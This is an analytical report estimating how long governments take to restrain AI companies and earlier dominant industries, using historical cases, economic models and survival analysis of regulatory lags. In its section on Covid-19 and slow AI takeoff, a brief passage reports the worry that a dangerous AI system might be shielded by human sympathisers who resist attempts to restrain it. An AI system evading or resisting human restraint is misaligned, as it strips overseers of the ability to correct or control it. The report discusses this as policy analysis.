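Competition authorities took an early interest in AI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began a review in May 2023. In January 2024 the European Commission opened a consultation on competition in generative AI, and the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about their AI investments and partnerships. The FTC's staff published a report a year later.

The binding orders so far mostly restrain older platforms. The American search ruling of 2025 stops Google from signing exclusive contracts for its Gemini assistant. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp. These orders help companies like OpenAI compete with Google and Meta. No authority is known to have used antitrust law to restrain a company that mainly develops AI models.

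Governments have done even less through tax. OpenAI was still making large losses in 2025, so a tax on its profits would have raised nothing. Digital services taxes, which mainly target advertising and marketplaces, don't cover most chatbot subscriptions. To get a share of the gains from AI, a government would probably have to create a new tax or collect more from profitable suppliers such as Nvidia.

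### Dates and lags

The table uses the same pairs and asterisks as before. For unfinished cases, it counts the time up to 2026. It separates safety rules from action on market power or tax, because combining them would make the response to economic power look faster than it has been.

| Case | First commercial operation | First official complaint or inquiry | Time to first law | Time to binding power | Time to effect |
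|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI safety | 2022* | 2023* | 2024: 2 / 1 | more than 4 / 3* | none shown: more than 4 / 3 |
| US: AI safety | 2022* | 2023 | more than 4 / 3* | 2026*: 4 / 3 | none shown: more than 4 / 3 |
| China: AI safety and content | 2022* | 2023 | 2023*: 1 / 0 | 2023: 1 / 0 | none shown: more than 4 / 3 |
| EU and US: AI market power and tax | 2022* | 2024* | more than 4 / 2 | more than 4 / 2* | none shown: more than 4 / 2 |

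Counting from the sale of GPT-3 in 2020 would add two years to the first number in each pair. The EU's complaint date is the date of the Italian case, although the Commission had proposed its law two years earlier. Counting Italy's order as binding power would reduce the EU's entry for binding power to 1 and 0 years. China's 2023 measure was a set of agency rules, not a statute. In the last row, counting the orders against Google and Meta as binding power would give a date of 2025, or 3 and 1 years.

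The American date for binding power is the least certain. The department withdrew the controls after 18 days, and if they therefore do not count, the entry becomes "more than 4 / 3". If state statutes count, the first American law came in 2025, which gives intervals of 3 and 2 years.

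## What makes governments respond faster or slower

The Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models within days of their release in June 2026 because it already had the legal power to do so. Governments have moved almost as fast in some earlier emergencies, even when they had to pass a new law first. These cases help explain why other responses took decades. They can also mislead, because governments rarely used these responses to take power from a company that wanted to keep it.

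### Five quick responses

On 14 February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks to keep a large Detroit bank from failing. This frightened depositors in other states. Silber (2009) reports in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that the currency held by the public rose from $5.47 billion to $7.25 billion in the four weeks to 8 March. President Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March and closed every bank in the country two days later. Congress received the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March and passed it that evening, before many members had a chance to read it, according to Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. The Act let the Federal Reserve issue currency backed by any of a bank's assets and let officials take control of weak banks.

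The measures took effect within a few weeks. The banks began to reopen on 13 March, and by the end of the month the public had returned about two-thirds of the cash. Silber thinks people returned it because the Act and the Federal Reserve's promise of unlimited currency amounted to full insurance of deposits. The economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore gave more credit to Roosevelt's later commitment to inflation. Share prices rose 15 per cent on 15 March, the first day of trading after the closure, which favours Silber's account.

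Congress could move this fast because Treasury staff had prepared the bill under the previous president, Herbert Hoover. The same officials could have acted earlier, but after Hoover lost the election in November 1932, he refused to act on the banks unless Roosevelt publicly endorsed the measure (Financial History, 2023). The handover therefore delayed the response by up to four months.

The Treasury also had a plan before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis. That February, Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff to work out options with the Federal Reserve, according to Brookings (2018). Bank Director's *Break the Glass* describes how two of Paulson's advisers showed the plan to Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke in April. They called it "Break the Glass", after a fire alarm behind glass.

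The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and Congress passed a $700 billion rescue on 3 October. By then the Treasury was dissatisfied with rescuing one firm at a time, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil* explains. The House had voted the rescue down on 29 September but passed it four days later, after share prices plunged. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy troubled mortgage assets, but on 14 October it announced that it would invest in the banks directly, which the law was broad enough to allow.

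On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell more than 600 points in about five minutes and then quickly rebounded. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved new trading halts on 10 June. If a large company's share price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading the shares for the next five minutes (SEC, 2010). The exchanges had proposed the rules, and the SEC approved them only as a six-month pilot. On 31 May 2012 it approved a replacement, which prevents trades outside a set price band, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). The SEC therefore took five weeks to approve the first halts and two years to approve their replacement.

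The pandemic relief of 2020 was larger than any of these. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March. On 25 March the Senate voted 96 to 0 for about $2 trillion in relief, and President Trump signed the law two days later.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 became law nearly a year after the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, although officials were already drafting a law before the bombing. In October President Truman urged Congress to pass the resulting bill, which allowed military officers to run atomic research and set prison terms of up to five years for scientists who shared atomic information. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how scientists who had worked on the bomb set up a small office in Washington and won the support of groups such as the League of Women Voters. Truman withdrew his support for the bill,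 and a Senate committee wrote a new one that put civilians in charge. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that the Senate approved the new bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July. Truman signed it on 1 August.

The table counts days from the shock to the law or rule. It includes two steamboat laws, which the next part discusses.

| Response | Shock | Days | What officials already had |
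|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Act, 1838 | *Moselle* explosion | 73 | No inspectors |
| Steamboat Act, 1852 | *Henry Clay* fire | 33 | Local inspectors |
| Emergency Banking Act, 1933 | Michigan closes its banks | 23 | Treasury draft; Federal Reserve |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Hiroshima | 360 | Draft, later abandoned; Army project |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | Lehman Brothers fails | 18 | Treasury plan; Federal Reserve |
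| Trading halts, 2010 | Crash of 6 May | 35 | SEC; proposal from the exchanges |
| Pandemic relief, 2020 | Pandemic declared | 16 | Agencies that could pay out money |

All five modern cases began with an obvious shock, and in each an existing agency could do much of the work. A ready proposal helped in 1933 and 2008, but in 1945 it provoked the opposition that delayed the law by ten months. Organised opposition seems to explain more of the difference in speed, because the slowest of the five responses was the only one that faced a sustained campaign.

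Most of the quick responses did not threaten powerful companies. In 1933, 2008 and 2020 the government offered support that the banks badly needed. In 2010 the exchanges wanted the rule. In 1946 the government already owned the atomic programme, so it had no private industry to overcome. These cases show that an American government can legislate in under a month, but not that it could restrain a large, unwilling company that quickly. High wartime taxes on the rich come closer to showing this, since they took money from people who had the means to resist.

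These cases are also a biased sample, since they are well known because the government acted. A fair test would include shocks to which governments did not respond.

### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats are a useful check because their accidents were visible and deadly from the start, yet effective rules took decades. Robert Fulton's boat made its trip up the Hudson in 1807. Boats soon competed on speed, and boiler explosions, fires and collisions became common. On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle*, which held the speed record from Cincinnati to St Louis, exploded at once. About 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing.

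Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July, 31 years after Fulton's trip. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a study in the Washington University Law Review, explains why it failed. The law required federal district judges to appoint inspectors, but judges knew little about boilers, and most people who did had a financial interest in building steamboats. Inspectors had to make sure that boilers were safe and lifeboats "suitable", but the law defined neither word, so one inspector might reject a boat that another would pass.

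On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay*, which had been racing another boat down the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, was wrecked just outside the Bronx. At least 70 people died. Congress passed a much more detailed steamboat law 33 days later. It specified which materials builders could use for boilers, required a water-pressure test, and made pilots and engineers obtain licences, but local officials still carried out the inspections. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with more than 2,400 people aboard, far more than it could safely carry. Probably over 1,700 died. Its crew had persuaded a boilermaker to patch a boiler that he thought needed a more thorough repair. In 1871 Congress created a central Steamboat Inspection Service.

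Congress acted quickly after a disaster in both 1838 and 1852. Counting from 1807, however, the first law took 31 years, the first detailed law 45 and a central inspection service 64. After a disaster, a legislature can decide within weeks and still leave enforcement weak, because in its hurry it may not know what to require and has no agency to ask.

Estimating how long a government will take to respond therefore requires more than predicting when the next disaster will happen, because economic power may never cause one. A monopoly that raises prices by a few per cent a year can do great harm without any single event for newspapers to report.

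### Learning while the industry grows

In 1838 Congress knew too little about boilers to write a good law. According to *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025), policymakers discover a technology's harms mainly by watching people use it, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry political power. By the time policymakers know which rule they want, the companies may be able to block it.

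According to Callander, a political economist at Stanford, an industry's political power depends not only on its wealth but also on how many votes it can deliver, how sympathetic the public is and where its supporters live. Railroads had workers and customers in many electoral districts, while an AI company may be as rich but employ far fewer people. Money can still buy considerable influence, as the cryptocurrency industry showed when it became the largest political donor in the 2024 American elections.

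In the model, slowing an industry's growth helps officials only if they learn partly from the passage of time. Suppose they will know what to do once the industry is ten times its present size, but the industry can block them once it is five times its present size. If learning and political power both depend only on size, the industry will be able to block officials before they know what to do, whether it grows over two years or twenty. Officials would then have to learn enough while the industry is smaller, or stop its growth from turning into influence.

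Callander's proposals take the second route. Congress could give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry becomes powerful. He suggests imagining how finance would look if the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s, but acknowledges that such an agency could still end up serving the industry. Lawmakers could also keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy, so that no single group has all three sources of influence.

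The history partly supports him. British railway companies helped weaken Gladstone's bill in 1844, and by 1867 even an advocate of nationalisation thought the network too expensive to buy. More recently, an early version of California's SB 1047 covered any AI model likely to perform as well as those above its computing threshold, but legislators removed that clause by the summer of 2024 after technology companies objected.

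Other cases fit Callander's argument badly. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act after the American rail network had nearly doubled in size since the House's first vote on rates in 1874. Standard Oil controlled most of the country's refining when the Sherman Act passed with one vote against it. As these companies grew, they made enemies of farmers, merchants and smaller refiners, who organised against them. In Britain, Parliament rejected Morrison's proposals in 1836, when the railway companies had only 403 miles of line. A government can thus pass up the chance to act while an industry is small and get another after the industry has become unpopular. Callander's argument is more convincing about the content of a law than about its timing, since both railway laws left the companies' freight charges largely alone.

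### Why regulators replaced courts

Wealth can also delay the enforcement of existing laws, as Standard Oil's treatment of judges and witnesses showed. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that such tactics made American courts fail injured workers too. Studies they cite found that families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and that roughly 40 per cent received nothing.

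Glaeser and Shleifer expect regulators to be harder to corrupt than courts because companies have less to gain from bribing them. Suppose a serious accident happens about once in a hundred years and costs the public $100 million. If the law relies on lawsuits, a company facing one will spend almost $100 million to escape it. If a regulator instead requires precautions that cost $1 million a year, bribing the inspector saves the company at most $1 million a year. The difference matters most when companies are much richer than their opponents. But Glaeser and Shleifer prefer lawsuits where courts are honest and strong, and they think having no rule may be best where officials are very easy to corrupt, because companies would pay to get around any rule.

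Steamboats fit the first half of this argument. Federal prosecutors charged the *Henry Clay*'s officers with manslaughter, but the surviving officers were all acquitted, so the threat of punishment after an accident was weak. The *Sultana* shows a problem with the second half, the case for regulation, because corruption and lax local inspection let a crew in a hurry sail with a bad boiler. Regulation needs an agency with enough money and independence to do the job.

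The theory explains why the United States moved from courts to agencies better than it explains the timing. Glaeser and Shleifer describe how the railroad magnates Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould bribed members of the New York legislature during their fight over the Erie railroad. Gould won by bribing more legislators and paying them more. If companies can buy legislators as well as judges, their wealth will also delay the law that creates the regulator. Once the agency exists, however, it can speed up the next response, as the SEC did in 2010.

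### Veto points

A law usually has to pass several veto points, such as a committee, two legislative chambers, a president and the courts. A simple calculation shows why their number matters. If a bill must pass *n* stages and has the same independent chance *p* of passing each, then

chance of success in one attempt = *p*ⁿ

A bill that has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of five stages has a 33 per cent chance of becoming law. If its supporters can try once in every two-year Congress, they will need about six years on average. With only one stage, they would need two and a half years.

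The stages are not really independent, because one party may control several of them and a single event may frighten the people at every stage. That is why emergencies change a bill's chances so much. If a crisis raises the chance at each stage to 98 per cent, the bill has a 90 per cent chance of passing on its first attempt. The American system had as many veto points in the crisis of 1933 as it did during the 13 years in which Congress failed to agree on a railroad law.

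Courts rule on a law after it has passed, and by then a crisis may be over. In 1905, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a New York law limiting bakers' working hours.

Fewer veto points do not guarantee a quick response either. Chinese officials took 107 days to investigate and fine Alibaba, but they had left a complaint about the same conduct unpunished since 2015. Veto points matter once someone in power wants to act. They can also protect existing regulation. The Senate filibuster in effect requires 60 of 100 votes to pass most bills. This makes it harder to create a regulator, but Callander points out that it also makes it harder for an industry's allies to abolish one.

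### The case for waiting

Waiting can be the better choice, even though long lags have looked like failures so far in this report. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart 2025) compares regulation to what finance specialists call a real option, the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. A company that is unsure about a new factory may do best to wait until it knows more about demand. Similarly, a government that has not yet passed a rule can still pass one when it understands the problem.

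The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck used real options to explain when firms invest. Their approach applies when a decision is hard to reverse, its benefits are uncertain, and the person making it has some choice about when to act. A post at Technology Liberation Front applied these three conditions to regulation, which often meets them all. Regulation tends to be hard to reverse because legislatures seldom repeal old rules.

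Suppose a technology is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. A permanent rule would prevent 100 units of harm if the technology is harmful, but destroy 80 units of benefit if it is harmless. If the government waits a year, it will learn which is true, but a harmful technology will do 20 units of harm in the meantime. Let *q* be the chance that the government can still impose the rule after that year.

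value of acting now = (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 80) = 10

value of waiting = *q* × 0.5 × 80 = 40*q*

If the government is certain to be able to act later, *q* is 1 and waiting is worth four times as much as acting now. If *q* falls below a quarter, acting now is better. The numbers are invented, but supporters and critics of the option argument do disagree about how large *q* is. Rinehart implicitly puts it near 1, partly because the federal government already has more than 500 rules, standards and other documents that bear on AI. In Callander's model, *q* falls as the industry grows.

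Early rules have done harm. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam vehicles on roads to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Its speed limits still applied when petrol cars appeared in the 1880s, and Parliament did not exempt light vehicles from them until 1896. The law review study of steamboats counts these "red flag" laws as regulation that backfired, though it is hard to know how much they held back British carmakers. A rule can also become useless without doing harm. The same study cites a projection that by 2029 training a model at SB 1047's computing threshold would cost $31 million, far below the bill's $100 million cost threshold.

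The history of steamboat law suggests that an early rule does less harm than the example assumes if lawmakers can revise it, and that officials can learn things from it that they would not learn by waiting. Congress replaced its vague 1838 Act with a stronger one in 1852, and replaced that with a stronger one still in 1871. But the first revision took 14 years, and many passengers died in the meantime.

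The option argument fails when delay is hard to reverse. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this case mathematically. In the model, people learn about a technology both by expanding its use and by letting time pass, but they cannot undo an expansion. The company that controls the technology may gain more from success than society does, or suffer less from failure. Holding back expansion now preserves the option to halt later if bad news arrives. This applies the real-option argument to the technology instead of the rule.

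Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, a regulator gets the highest guaranteed result by capping how far the company can expand the technology by each date and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. This holds when the regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants. Of the policies that do this well, the cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, which is in doubt when governments are slow. It also does not show that AI is irreversible in the sense the model requires. A company can withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and a government may struggle to break up a firm on which much of the economy depends.

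### Did Covid-19 show how governments would handle AI?

The pandemic gave AI researchers a recent example of governments facing a fast-growing danger. In June 2020 many of them were debating "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or transforms the economy. A common view was that a gradual takeoff would be safer than a sudden one because institutions would have time to respond. Victoria Krakovna's 2020 post *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* questioned this. She argued that the pandemic had offered the same advantages and that most institutions had wasted them:

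- **Experience.** Governments had dealt with earlier epidemics such as SARS, but they did not adapt the lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread.
- **Warning.** Western governments had at least a month while the virus spread in China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing.
- **Agreement.** As late as March 2020 people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu, and those who wanted early action looked as if they were panicking.

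Krakovna concluded that, without better institutions, a gradual takeoff might not be much safer than a sudden one. She called the argument fairly speculative.

Some people replied that the comparison was too pessimistic. Most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if they had several years to respond to AI. Researchers could also study the faults of weaker AI systems and fix them before building stronger ones, whereas nobody can prevent every new disease. Another objection was that the virus appeared suddenly, so the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. Krakovna answered that governments' poor preparation before 2020 was the relevant evidence of how they would handle a slow takeoff, while their response during 2020 was better evidence of how they would handle one that took months.

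Other replies were more pessimistic, arguing that the failures over testing and masks involved problems that experts already understood, while AI would probably bring less familiar ones. People would also disagree about AI along political lines, and some might side with a dangerous system and resist any attempt to restrain it.

Measuring the delay in doublings helps settle part of this dispute. Infections that double every three days grow about a thousandfold in a month, so they could double ten times during the month's warning that Western governments had. OpenAI's revenue doubled about every seven months between 2023 and 2025, so a two-month response would take less than a third of the doubling time. The optimists are therefore right that a response as fast as the one in 2020 would be adequate for an industry growing at that pace.

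Governments responded to Covid-19 in 2020 after deaths had made the danger plain, and there may be no such signal before AI concentrates economic power. AI companies, unlike the virus, also have shareholders and lobbyists who could oppose restrictions. Both differences made it politically easier to act against Covid-19, so governments would probably take longer to restrain AI companies than the 2020 response suggests.

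In a later comment under the post, someone who appears to be Krakovna wrote that governments had improved somewhat with practice. They generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, although some imposed travel bans after the variant was already spreading at home. This is modest evidence that a series of smaller AI accidents would speed up later responses, at least to similar accidents.

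### Adjusting an estimate

Readers can use the table to adjust a starting estimate from a similar historical case. Because the conditions overlap, adjusting for each one separately can count the same advantage twice. For example, a crisis shortens the lag partly by helping a bill get past veto points.

| Condition | Adjust the lag | Part of the lag most affected |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden disaster with obvious victims | Down | Decision |
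| Harm that builds up gradually | Up | Recognition |
| An agency that already has a suitable legal power | Down, often sharply | Time to binding power |
| A ready proposal that the main interest groups accept | Down | Decision |
| Rich, organised companies that would lose from the measure | Up | Decision and enforcement |
| Several bodies that must agree, or an untested legal power | Up | Decision and enforcement |
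| A government that wants the industry to grow | Up | Recognition and decision |
| A change of government during the crisis | Up by months | Decision |

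## Combining the cases into one estimate

Together, the dated cases suggest that a government takes about seven years from the first official complaint to use a binding power against a new concentration of economic power. With only 19 cases, the true median could plausibly be anywhere from two to 20 years. A measurable effect on prices, market share or tax usually took much longer, and in most cases nobody has yet shown one.

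### The combined table

Each pair gives the lag from the first commercial operation, then the lag from the first official complaint or inquiry, as in the earlier tables. A plus sign marks an unfinished case or a lag known only as a minimum. A dash means an older law already applied. Where a date is disputed, the pair uses the main reading from that case's table.

| Case | Start dates | Time to first law | Time to binding power | Time to effect |
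|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: railways | 1830 / 1836 | 10 / 4 | 63 / 57 | 64+ / 58+ |
| US: railroads | 1830 / 1866 | 57 / 21 | 76 / 40 | 76+ / 40+ |
| US: Standard Oil | 1870 / 1876 | 20 / 14 | 41 / 35 | 43 / 37 |
| US: IBM | 1953 / 1969 | – | 3 / 0 | 29+ / 13+ |
| US: Xerox | 1959 / 1973 | – | 16 / 2 | 18 / 4 |
| US: AT&T | 1877 / 1913 | – | 37 / 1 | 107+ / 71+ |
| US: Microsoft | 1981 / 1990 | – | 14 / 5 | 20+ / 11+ |
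| EU: Google | 1998 / 2010 | 24 / 12 | 19 / 7 | 28+ / 16+ |
| US: Google | 1998 / 2011 | 28+ / 15+ | 27 / 14 | 28+ / 15+ |
| US: Meta | 2004 / 2019 | 22+ / 7+ | 22+ / 7+ | 22+ / 7+ |
| China: Alibaba | 2003 / 2015 | 15 / 3 | 18 / 6 | 23+ / 11+ |
| US: tax on industrial fortunes | 1870 / 1893 | 43 / 20 | 43 / 20 | 47 / 24 |
| Venezuela: oil tax | 1917 / 1920 | 26 / 23 | 26 / 23 | 26 / 23 |
| Saudi Arabia: oil tax | 1939 / 1950 | 11 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 11 / 0 |
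| Britain: North Sea oil tax | 1975 / 1973 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 4 / 6 |
| Norway: North Sea oil tax | 1971 / 1974 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 9 / 6 |
| France: digital services tax | 1998 / 2013 | 21 / 6 | 21 / 6 | 28+ / 13+ |
| OECD minimum tax | 1998 / 2013 | 24 / 9 | 26 / 11 | 28+ / 13+ |
| EU and US: AI market power and tax | 2022 / 2024 | 4+ / 2+ | 4+ / 2+ | 4+ / 2+ |
| *EU: AI safety* | 2022 / 2023 | 2 / 1 | 4+ / 3+ | 4+ / 3+ |
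| *US: AI safety* | 2022 / 2023 | 4+ / 3+ | 4 / 3 | 4+ / 3+ |
| *China: AI safety and content* | 2022 / 2023 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 4+ / 3+ |

The government had binding power over IBM's computers before the 1969 complaint, so the lag to binding power is zero. Neither the IBM case nor the Microsoft case has a demonstrated effect, so their counts stop when the cases ended, in 1982 and 2001. Norway's tax took effect no later than 1980, and the table uses that year.

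The calculations exclude the three rows in italics because they concern safety. Of the remaining 19 cases, 15 have an entry for a first law. The medians below use only finished cases.

| Measure | Finished cases | Median and range from first operation | Median and range from first complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first law | 12 of 15 | 20.5 (0–57) | 7.5 (0–23) |
| Time to binding power | 17 of 19 | 21 (0–76) | 6 (0–57) |
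| Time to effect | 7 of 19 | 18 (4–47) | 6 (0–37) |

The calculations below start from the first complaint unless otherwise noted, because many of the companies were small for years after they opened. The longer figures, which start from when each company opened, are the ones to use for estimating how long a new company will go unchecked after its launch.

### Why a plain average misleads

The mean time to binding power is 13.5 years, more than twice the median. The two railroad cases and Standard Oil account for over half of the total years, so the mean mostly reflects the nineteenth century. The median avoids this problem but has several of the mean's other problems.

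The median time to using a binding power and the median time to effect are both six years, even though a state usually has to use a binding power before it can have an effect. The medians match because the second one leaves out 12 slow or unfinished cases. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) describes the two usual mistakes in handling unfinished cases. Dropping them throws away the time they are known to have lasted, and treating them as finished makes the wait look too short.

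A published figure for AI has the same flaw. Failure First, a project on the safety of AI-controlled robots, tracked 90 AI failures and vulnerabilities in *How long does it take for a government to respond*. It measured the time from the first public description of each problem to when a regulator could enforce a rule against it. The median was 5.6 years, but only nine of the 90 had reached that point, so the median for all 90 is almost certainly longer.

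Famous cases are also over-represented. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covers 14 "well-known hazards", including asbestos, whose first clear warning came in 1898. Hazards that regulators dealt with promptly rarely become well known, so a collection like this is likely to contain long lags. Liu chose late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany as clear examples of institutions that failed to adjust, and warns that they do not show what usually happens. The cases here are famous too, although some, such as Alibaba, are famous because the state moved quickly.

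A company that no official ever complained about has no complaint date, so it can't enter the table even as an unfinished case. Leaving out these companies makes governments look faster than they are.

Nine of the 19 cases are American. They share one constitution, one Supreme Court and, in most of the antitrust cases, one statute, so they provide less evidence than cases from nine separate countries would. Four of the cases also stem from the growth of one company, Google.

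### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Medical researchers have a standard way to use unfinished cases, because some patients are still alive when a study ends. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the method, called the Kaplan-Meier estimate, with data from cancer patients. Applied to regulatory lags, the formula is:

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over all response dates up to t

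- **t** is the number of years since the first official complaint.
- **S(t)** is the estimated share of cases in which the state has still not used a binding power after *t* years.
- **A response date** is a lag at which at least one case ended, such as 5 or 14 years.
- **d** is the number of cases that ended at that date.
- **n** is the number of cases still waiting just before it.

*Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* illustrates the multiplication with a patient in intensive care. The chance of surviving three days is the chance of surviving the first day, times the chance of surviving the second for a patient who survived the first, times the chance of surviving the third for a patient who survived the first two. A case with no government response yet counts in *n* until observation ends, and is then removed without being counted as a response.

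| Years since complaint | Still waiting (n) | Responses (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 2 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| 1 | 17 | 2 | 0.882 | 0.789 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.684 |
| 5 | 12 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.627 |
| 6 | 11 | 2 | 0.818 | 0.513 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.456 |
| 11 | 7 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.391 |
| 14 | 6 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.326 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.261 |
| 23 | 4 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.195 |
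| 35 | 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.130 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.065 |
| 57 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the 19 cases, Saudi Arabia and IBM, end at year 0, so the estimated share still running is 17/19, or 0.895. Two more end at year 1, which lowers it to 0.895 × 15/17 = 0.789. Thirteen cases remain after year 2, but the AI case has only been running for two years and drops out, so *n* is 12 at year 5. Meta drops out in the same way after year 7.

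The median response time is seven years, the first point at which S(t) falls to a half or less. About a quarter of the cases still had no response after 20 years. If we count from the first commercial operation, the median is 26 years.

Unfinished cases made little difference here because there were only two. The same calculation raises the median time to first law from 7.5 to 9 years. It raises the median time to effect from 6 to 37 years, because 12 of the 19 cases have no dated effect. The 37-year figure depends heavily on Standard Oil, since only four cases had been followed that long. A safer conclusion is that a measurable effect often takes more than two decades.

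### How uncertain the estimate is

Greenwood's formula gives approximate 95 per cent limits for a Kaplan-Meier estimate. In the form used by *Using Quadratic Programming to Reconstruct Data From Published Survival and Competing Risks*, with a sum over the response dates up to *t*, it is:

S(t) × (1 ± 1.96 × √(sum of d / (n × (n − d))))

At seven years the sum is 0.066 and its square root is 0.257, so the limits are 0.456 × (1 ± 0.503), or 0.23 and 0.69. Between 23 and 69 per cent of similar cases would still be waiting after seven years. Repeating the calculation at each date shows that 50 per cent lies within the limits from year 2 until year 20, which gives the range for the median.

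*Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* notes that Greenwood's formula tends to understate the uncertainty, and describes an alternative based on an "effective" number of cases, (n − d)/S(t). At seven years this number is 8/0.456, or about 17.5, and using it moves the limits by less than one percentage point.

A larger problem is that these limits account only for chance. They are valid only if the cases are independent and an unfinished case is as likely to end later as any other that has lasted as long. Clark and colleagues call this second condition "noninformative" censoring. It is doubtful for Meta, which has already won in the trial court, and for IBM, whose case ended because the government gave up. The next table shows how the median time to binding power changes with the choice of cases and dates.

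| Version | Median, years from first complaint |
|---|---|
| The 19 cases as above | 7 |
| With the three AI safety rows | 6 |
| Non-American cases only | 6 |
| American cases only | 14 |
| Later outcomes for AT&T, IBM and Microsoft | 11 |
| With five invented powers still unchecked after 30 years | 14 |

The fifth version excludes the early, narrow settlements that left AT&T, IBM and Microsoft dominant. It instead uses AT&T's 1984 breakup and Microsoft's 2001 settlement, and treats the IBM case as unfinished. Six of the nine non-American cases are taxes, compared with only one of the American cases, so the gap between the two groups does not prove that American institutions are slower.

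Changing the date of a very slow case, however, does not affect the median. The Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Interstate Commerce Act* credits both the Elkins Act of 1903 and the Hepburn Act with strengthening the railroad commission. Using 1903 would cut the American railroad lag from 40 years to 37 but leave the median at seven.

Seven years is a reasonable starting estimate for how long a state takes to make its first binding step of any kind. If a dominant company resists, 10 to 15 years seems safer, because most of the adjustments that make the cases more like that situation lengthen the lag.

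### Lag in doublings

The table below gives the lag, in doublings, from the first complaint to the first binding power for the cases with usable growth figures. The measure of growth is miles of line for the railroads, American crude output for Standard Oil, and revenue for the internet companies. For the French tax, it is Google's revenue.

| Case | Lag in years | Average doubling time, years | Lag in doublings | Growth during the lag |
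|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Alibaba | 6 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 9 times |
| EU: Google | 7 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 4 times |
| France: digital services tax | 6 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3 times |
| US: Google | 14 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 11 times |
| US: Standard Oil | 35 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 24 times |
| Britain: railways | 57 | 10.2 | 5.6 | 49 times |
| US: railroads | 40 | 15.4 | 2.6 | 6 times |

When governments take about equally long to respond to two industries or companies, the faster-growing one will have grown more by the time they act. American oil output grew 24-fold in 35 years, while the railroad network grew sixfold in 40. Alibaba grew more in six years than Google did during the seven years of the European case.

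Across all seven cases, faster growth did not mean more doublings before governments responded. The four internet cases grew fastest but doubled an average of 2.5 times, compared with 4.3 for the three older cases, because governments responded to them sooner. The longest lag is almost ten times the shortest when measured in years, but less than four times the shortest when measured in doublings.

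The evidence is too weak to conclude that states respond after an industry has doubled about three times, whatever its speed. Industries usually grow more slowly as they mature, so a long lag contains fewer doublings than its length suggests. The cases also measure growth in different units (miles, barrels and revenue), and revenue rises with inflation. The median of 3.2 doublings is still a useful second check on an estimate in years. OpenAI's revenue doubled slightly more times than that between 2023 and 2025.

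### Have lags become shorter?

Sorting the cases by the date of the first complaint gives a mixed answer. Unfinished cases count in these medians as before.

| First complaint | Cases | Median time to binding power from first operation | Median time to binding power from first complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1836–1920 | 6 | 42 | 29 |
| 1950–1990 | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 2010–2024 | 7 | 21 | 7 |

Governments responded much faster after 1950 than before, but they took longer in the most recent period than in the middle one. The groups are small and contain different kinds of cases. Half of the cases in the middle period are oil taxes, and the other half are American companies that settled under an antitrust law already in force.

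The early cases were slow partly because the state had to build the power it needed. According to the National Archives, railroads were the first industry the federal government regulated, so Congress had no existing agency to turn to. Governments have to build that power only once, so although lags have probably shortened over the long run, there is little reason to expect them to keep shrinking.

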